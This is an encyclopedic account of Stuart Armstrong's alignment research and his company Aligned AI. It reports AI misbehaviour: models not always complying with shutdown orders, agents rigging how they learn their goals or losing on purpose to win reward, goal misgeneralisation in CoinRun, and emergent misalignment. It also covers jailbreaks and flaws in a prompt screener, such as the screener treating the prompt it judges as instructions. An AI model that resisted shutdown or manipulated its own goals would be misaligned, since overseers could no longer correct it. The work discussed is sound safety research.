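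Later writers have drawn different conclusions from this work. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, cites it among results suggesting that no mechanism inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop, and therefore favours outside controls, such as limits on a system's permissions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists it among the formal results that people use to argue that shutdown need not be so difficult. Thorstad thinks the case that shutdown is difficult depends on strong assumptions, for example that an agent would care little about human preferences even after an urgent warning. Tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that current models usually, but not always, stop when given a clear order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven models complied fully in every scenario.

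### What behaviour reveals about preferences

An AI that pursued the right goal from the start would need less correction. Nobody can write down everything people want, so many researchers hope machines can learn it from human behaviour. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function that explains what a person does. It normally assumes that people act rationally, apart from random mistakes. But human mistakes often follow a pattern, so a machine would have to work out a person's goals and their irrationality together.

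Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Sören Mindermann did the work at FHI. They described a person as a reward function R plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy. Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward function | Meaning |
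|---|---|---|
| Rational | R | The person likes tea and chooses what they like. |
| Anti-rational | −R | The person dislikes tea and always chooses what they like least. |
| Indifferent | 0 | The person wants nothing and would choose tea whatever the reward. |

All three predict the same choice every time, so further observation can't distinguish them. The same construction works for any policy. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour.

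Observing a person's behavior rules out no reward function, so a machine that acts on its conclusions about that person's reward function could do very badly. Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. Armstrong and Mindermann applied an earlier theorem, which says that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. Even a machine that knew everything a person would ever do therefore couldn't rule out regret that large.

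Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out these degenerate explanations. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation of a policy must contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate explanations are barely more complex than the policy. With the rational planner, for example, the program only has to give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

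A realistic explanation has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, experimenters have found that people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. The explanation would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Occam's razor therefore favours the degenerate explanations, which are simpler. It also doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program.

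Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate explanations are simple in any reasonable programming language, though what counts as reasonable is disputed. They conjectured, but did not prove, that realistic explanations are much more complex, and supported this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person.

Armstrong and his co-author concluded that a machine needs "normative assumptions" to infer what people want. These are assumptions about people's values or rationality that the machine can't get from observation. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. Armstrong and his co-author called one attempt by other researchers a promising start. The other researchers' system begins with a planner that is rational apart from random errors,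 then adapts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. But this system also relies on an assumption that people are close to rational.

### Agents that learn their own goals

A machine could also learn what to do by asking. But Armstrong (2015) noticed, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, that an agent that follows its current values while learning new ones has a reason to manipulate what it learns. He later returned to the problem with three DeepMind researchers, Orseau, Jan Leike and Shane Legg.

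*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares an agent that learns its reward function while acting to a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor earns 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask, and does best by asking the mother. The paper calls such a learning process riggable because the agent's actions change which reward function it expects to learn.

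In an uninfluenceable process, facts about the world settle the reward function and the agent only discovers them. This would be the case if both parents were certain to agree. An agent can also influence some processes that it can't rig. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

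The researchers tested the career example in a small grid world, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the score. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent walked over to ask her anyway and scored 9.5. It could have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money, but only her answer would make banking its official goal. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money while its goal was still undecided. It calculated that this was worth 4.9, but by the correct standard it scored −0.1. The researchers also proved that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its rewards would make an agent choose something worse under every goal it might learn.

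Their solution resembles the one for the wristband robot. An agent told to maximise whatever reward people will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. People can instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never switched it on, so that forging the message doesn't help it.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged a serious drawback. A process that people can alter while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so to prevent rigging, people would have to settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This conflicts with the aim of Armstrong's earlier work, which was to let people correct an AI after building it.

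### Writing on the forums

Armstrong developed many of these ideas in posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In the LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he compares his correction with making an AI believe that an event is impossible. He warns that an advanced AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. He also suggests making a question-answering AI indifferent to the effects of its answers by passing each one through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing it before anyone reads it.

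One reader objected with a case much like the coin and the arm, in which an indifferent AI could arrange for people to try to kill it unless it won the lottery. It would have won in most worlds where nobody tried to kill it, so it would value the whole plan as highly as a win. Armstrong directed the reader to his 2010 report and offered to continue the discussion until they were both satisfied. The report's preferred trigger, a quantum measurement, blocks this plan because the AI can't tie the measurement to the lottery, but a button that people press doesn't block it.

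His later posts also contributed to papers. The counterfactual method in the 2020 paper draws on his 2017 post "Counterfactually uninfluenceable agents". The paper also cites a post about an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. The algorithm's reward depends on the user typing the password correctly, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

In 2019 Armstrong posted a research agenda for synthesising a person's preferences into a utility function. He started from "partial preferences", the small comparisons people make in their heads when they imagine two situations and judge one to be better. He proposed collecting and combining these comparisons, using the person's views about their own preferences to help settle conflicts. Treating the comparisons as evidence of what someone values is itself a normative assumption, of the kind he and Mindermann had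 argued any such method would need.

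## Why did he co-found Aligned AI, and what has it produced?

Armstrong met his co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, through his work on the limits of inferring preferences. She was living in San Francisco when he gave a talk arguing that an AI will misjudge what people want if it knows only how they behave. She told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, that the meeting led to a long research collaboration and then to the company. Gorman became its chief executive.

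They set up the company in Oxford. Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* gives its incorporation date as 13 December 2021. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* dates the public launch to February 2022 and calls the firm a benefit corporation, meaning a business that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Companies House, the British company register, lists it as an ordinary private limited company.

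In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread the founders held in March 2022, Gorman explained why they had chosen a business over a charity. She had sometimes asked Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building, and he would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar companies would build it in. Aligned AI was their answer to her next question, "But what about everybody else?" She also hoped to attract talented people who might otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere so they could give money away.

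One reader wondered why companies would buy the product if no law required it. Gorman compared it to the software engineers use to design bridges. Engineers want that software with or without regulation because they don't want their bridges to collapse, and companies likewise want to avoid the costs of an AI that goes wrong.

Armstrong's more urgent reason, given in his launch post, was that he expected superintelligence to arrive soon after the first AGI, leaving little time to work out how to make it safe. The company therefore planned to sell alignment for more limited systems first, get it into wide use and gradually upgrade it.

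### Model splintering and value extrapolation

The product was to be based on an idea Armstrong had been developing since about 2020. An AI tends to learn a simple stand-in for its designers' intended goal because the stand-in fits the training data. When the AI later becomes more capable or the world changes, its picture of the world grows more detailed. A single concept may then split into several, and the original goal doesn't specify which of them matters. Armstrong calls this model splintering. His proposed remedy, value extrapolation, is to have the AI's reward function change along with its picture of the world.

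In the question-and-answer thread, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. Its trainers want a world with happy people. The AI might conclude that it should make people happy or make more videos of happy people, and the second conclusion fits its training better. Armstrong wanted the AI to consider that the trainers might have meant the first, and to pursue both goals.

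He claimed that solving value extrapolation is necessary and "almost sufficient" for alignment. The case for "necessary" is that other approaches fail. People can easily give examples of an AI having a low impact on the world, or of a question-answering AI giving safe advice. They can also find definitions that separate these examples from dangerous ones, but the definitions fail in new situations. Armstrong later came to a similar view of corrigibility, writing in a LessWrong comment that nobody can build it without giving the AI at least some human values. This is a change of emphasis from utility indifference, which was attractive because designers didn't need to understand the AI's goals.

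The "almost sufficient" claim is harder to support. Armstrong argued that an AI able to extrapolate values could draw correct conclusions from imperfect human data. This describes what a solution would achieve but doesn't show that anyone can find one.

### Objections to the plan

The launch post drew good wishes and some sharp questions. One reader who knew Armstrong's earlier work downvoted it because it announced new optimism without saying what had changed. Armstrong replied that the problem was central to alignment, so progress on it would be progress on alignment in general, and that he and Gorman had already generated some key concepts. His reply explains why he chose the problem but doesn't identify a breakthrough.

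Another reader thought the idea sounded like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's much older proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong answered that Yudkowsky's method extrapolates the person, first defining an idealised human and then deriving values from that definition. Armstrong said his own method extends concepts from one model of the world to another, and can start without any knowledge of humans. He also thought that Yudkowsky's proposal depends on a solution to the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie an AI's internal symbols to real things, and that value extrapolation partly solves this problem. A third reader skimmed Yudkowsky's paper and still thought the two proposals were basically the same.

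The most searching question was how anyone would know that the problem had been solved. Armstrong said the answer would have to come from understanding the algorithm and proving theorems about it, since watching its behaviour wouldn't be enough. Pressed for details, he compared the task to the moon landing, which NASA could judge likely to succeed before trying it because its engineers had solved the component problems and tested many of their assumptions. For value extrapolation, the evidence would include:

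- success in cases people can test completely, such as an AI that runs a school from a list of moral principles
- strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations
- failed attempts to break the method
- a look inside the AI that turns up what the theory predicts

The questioner replied that researchers were already aiming for most of this. They said that only the theory of extreme cases would be new, and that it looked about as hard as understanding how machines generalise at all. Armstrong agreed that the list wasn't very novel.

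Readers also asked whose values the AI would extrapolate. Armstrong planned to find a method acceptable to one person and generalise from there. He had suggested in the post that humans are good at extrapolating values, but a reader pointed out that humans do this among similar people who gain by cooperating and who rarely keep power after an extreme failure. Armstrong said he didn't put much weight on the comparison.

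#### The exchange with Soares and Bensinger

*On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (Soares, 2022), published that July, included a longer argument between the founders and two MIRI researchers, Soares and Rob Bensinger. Much of the argument concerned the company's first experiments, which used image classifiers. In one benchmark, the training pictures showed faces with a word written on them, and the expression always matched the word. The classifier was then given unlabelled pictures in which they didn't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It was supposed to detect that either the expression or the word could explain its labels, and so to produce more than one candidate for its goal.

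The same problem occurs in medicine. A classifier meant to detect collapsed lungs may instead learn to detect the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them, because the drains are easier to see.

Bensinger doubted that making a classifier more cautious would do much to make an AGI safe. He thought the two tasks were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator, and he worried that calling both "alignment" would give a false sense of progress. Gorman agreed that AGI alignment isn't just a larger version of the smaller problem. But she argued that if researchers had to lay the foundations before AGI arrived, they needed a version they could study now. Armstrong, who had spent a decade on mostly theoretical work, added that philosophy and mathematics had stopped producing insights into how to extend reward functions, perhaps temporarily, and that the next ones would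 have to come from experiments.

Soares wasn't persuaded. He worried about what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. As he understood it, the company's method was essentially to have an AI ask for labels on ambiguous data. He considered that worth doing but shallow, because it helps only if people can already get a powerful AI to pursue a concept of their choosing. In a comment, Armstrong apologised for again failing to explain himself and said that asking for labels was a minor part of the method. The aim was to have the AI generate several extrapolations of its goal, including some that humanity would survive, and then to select among them.

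### CoinRun

The company got its best-known result by testing both steps in CoinRun, a video game OpenAI created in 2018 to study how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to a coin. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and the level ends if it hits an obstacle or runs out of its 1,000 time steps.

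Other researchers had noticed that the coin always lay at the right-hand end. So during training, the reward for getting the coin, R, is identical to a reward for reaching the right-hand end, R′. When researchers move the coin, the two rewards differ. An agent that still plays skilfully but now maximises R′ instead of R shows "goal misgeneralisation".

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels of *CoinRun* for 200 million time steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a crude baseline that only moved or jumped to the right. In one level the trained agent ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely. In another it stayed on the left, although the coin was within reach, because monsters stood between it and the far end. It had evidently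 learned to go right, and its small advantage over the baseline probably came from avoiding monsters and lava.

The company's method is ACE, short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". The ACE agent received the usual rewards in the training levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved and no rewards, saving images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the goal, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin.

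The researchers used the hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two. For the second agent, ACE selected a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and a person picked the image that showed the right goal. That agent then practised for 100,000 time steps in the changed levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over the baseline (percentage points) |
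|---|---|---|
| Baseline (always heads right) | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement on the standard agent, but that figure refers to the margin over the baseline. The success rate rose by about a fifth, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The agent's behaviour is better evidence that its goal had changed. It turned back for the coin where the standard agent stayed at the wall, and went straight for the coin when monsters were near.

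The comparison isn't quite even, since the standard agent got no practice in the changed levels. The best score also depended on a person making the selection, a step Armstrong had described to Soares as central to the method. The prudent agent doesn't need a person to choose because it acts on an average of the hypotheses. But this protects people only if the right hypothesis is among them, and real situations can offer far more than two. ACE is also proprietary, so the paper describes its inputs and outputs but not the algorithm.

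Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, brought the result to a wider audience. His article describes ACE as testing its hypotheses against new data until one fits, but doesn't mention the human choice. It also says the best previous software scored 59%, whereas in the paper that is the score of the standard agent the team trained for comparison. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted an AI to find the right goal the first time it met something unfamiliar.

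An author of the earlier CoinRun study told the team that their scoring method was reasonable, although it differed from the one in that study. On the Alignment Forum, a reader questioned how much the problem matters for the most dangerous systems. The reader argued that an AI able to do scientific research would notice that two goals fit its data, then run an experiment or ask somebody to find out which was right. An AI that couldn't do this would also be too limited to improve itself. The argument assumes that a capable AI would want to know which goal its designers intended, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to ensure.

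Armstrong also reported that ACE had separated smiles from frowns when every smiling face in the labelled data had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. The bars are much easier for a program to learn than the expressions. When a reader asked how to tell which feature the program was using, Armstrong suggested running it on frowns with red bars and smiles with blue ones.

### Products and policy

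By September 2023 the company had raised $730,000 from individual investors at a valuation of $24 million, and had applied for a patent on ACE. In EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI*, Gorman lists two other methods that became products, EquitAI and ClassifAI. EquitAI restricts a language model to text without gender bias, while another product, faAIr, measures and ranks gender bias in models. In September 2023 EquitAI and faAIr won a CogX prize for reducing bias in algorithms, according to a company announcement in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI's breakthrough enables AI systems to "think" in human-like concepts*. Gorman told Lev-Ram that summer that the company had more sales enquiries than it could handle. These products address ordinary commercial problems, which fits the plan to start with limited systems.

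In March 2023 the founders also published an article with Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton on the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. The OECD's profile of Armstrong lists it as *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*. They were concerned that an algorithm can "hack" people's preferences and change the person. A system rewarded for satisfying users can score well by giving them what they want, or by getting them to want what it already offers. Armstrong had studied a similar danger in his work on riggable learning, where an agent gains by influencing what it learns about its goal.

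### Work on language models

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Gorman and Armstrong proposed having a second language model read each prompt first. They asked it to play a cautious safety expert, nicknamed "GPT-Eliezer" after Yudkowsky, and to decide whether the prompt was safe to pass to a chatbot. They released the program as open source.

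Discussion on LessWrong exposed weaknesses in the screener. It gave its verdict before its reasons, so, as Armstrong conceded, the reasons only justified a verdict already given. He agreed to reverse the order. The screener could also treat the prompt it was judging as instructions. Armstrong suggested marking the prompt's beginning and end with a random string until developers could train models to distinguish the two. The AI researcher Beth Barnes agreed with the aim but doubted that the random string would work on long prompts. The approach interested Armstrong mainly because it might improve as language models did.

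He returned to prompt screening in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), which applies it to jailbreaks that succeed through repeated attempts. A useful screener must also let harmless requests through. Armstrong reported that a screener running on Anthropic's Claude blocked none of a set of normal prompts, while one running on Meta's LLaMA blocked only a question about how to meet "hot girls in my area".

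Screening for requests for help with biological weapons was harder to assess. The screener blocked none of the mundane prompts, but a reader pointed out that these had nothing to do with biology. Armstrong agreed that a better test would use questions between everyday matters and weapons research. He wasn't sure what those questions would be, because the same laboratory skills serve good and bad purposes.

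#### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues reported that when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples of insecure computer code, it began to express extreme and harmful views on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Armstrong was excited at first, because if a single feature inside a model controlled misalignment, researchers could measure and reduce it.

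His team replicated the model and came to doubt this. In a LessWrong post that March, they proposed that the extra training had damaged the controls OpenAI had added to the original text predictor. They compared these controls to a superego. With them damaged, the model would be closer to a program that continues text as people on the internet might. For instance, when a user described himself as a Muslim, it answered as if it were Muslim too.

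If this was right, the altered model should sound more human. The team chose prompts that people and GPT-4o would probably answer differently. In some, the user claimed to be a devout Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or, as a control, Jedi, and asked what the model thought of God. Another told the model to act drunk and asked what excited it most. The team collected 100 responses from each model and had an unmodified GPT-4o judge whether a human or a language model had written them. It attributed far more of the altered model's answers to humans than the original model's. The difference was large for the Christian, Muslim and Hindu prompts, smaller but still significant for the Buddhist one, and not significant for the Jedi one.

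A researcher on the original study found the post frustrating. The study had already reported that the altered models were less coherent and often behaved normally. It had also included two control models, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Neither became misaligned in the same way, so the researcher wanted Armstrong's team to test them too. The lack of that test is a serious gap, because if the controls sounded equally human, a loss of inhibition couldn't explain why only one model became misaligned. Armstrong said the suggestion was worth looking into and proposed another test, using questions on which GPT-4o behaves worse than the average person.

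The post acknowledged results that didn't fit the hypothesis. Training on secure code also reduced coherence but didn't cause misalignment, and training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, caused misalignment that the hypothesis couldn't explain. Later evidence is also hard for the hypothesis to explain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that April, Evans (2025) said the effect also appears in models that haven't yet been trained on human preferences, which have fewer controls to lose. Evans suggested instead that the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area while nothing keeps the model aligned elsewhere.

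### Later roles

Kahn and AI Speakers Agency both describe Armstrong as Aligned AI's chief technology officer. The agency also lists him as an adviser to AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research. Companies House recorded Aligned AI as active after its annual confirmation statement of 28 March 2024, and an EA Forum entry last edited on 6 May 2025 still described it as operating.
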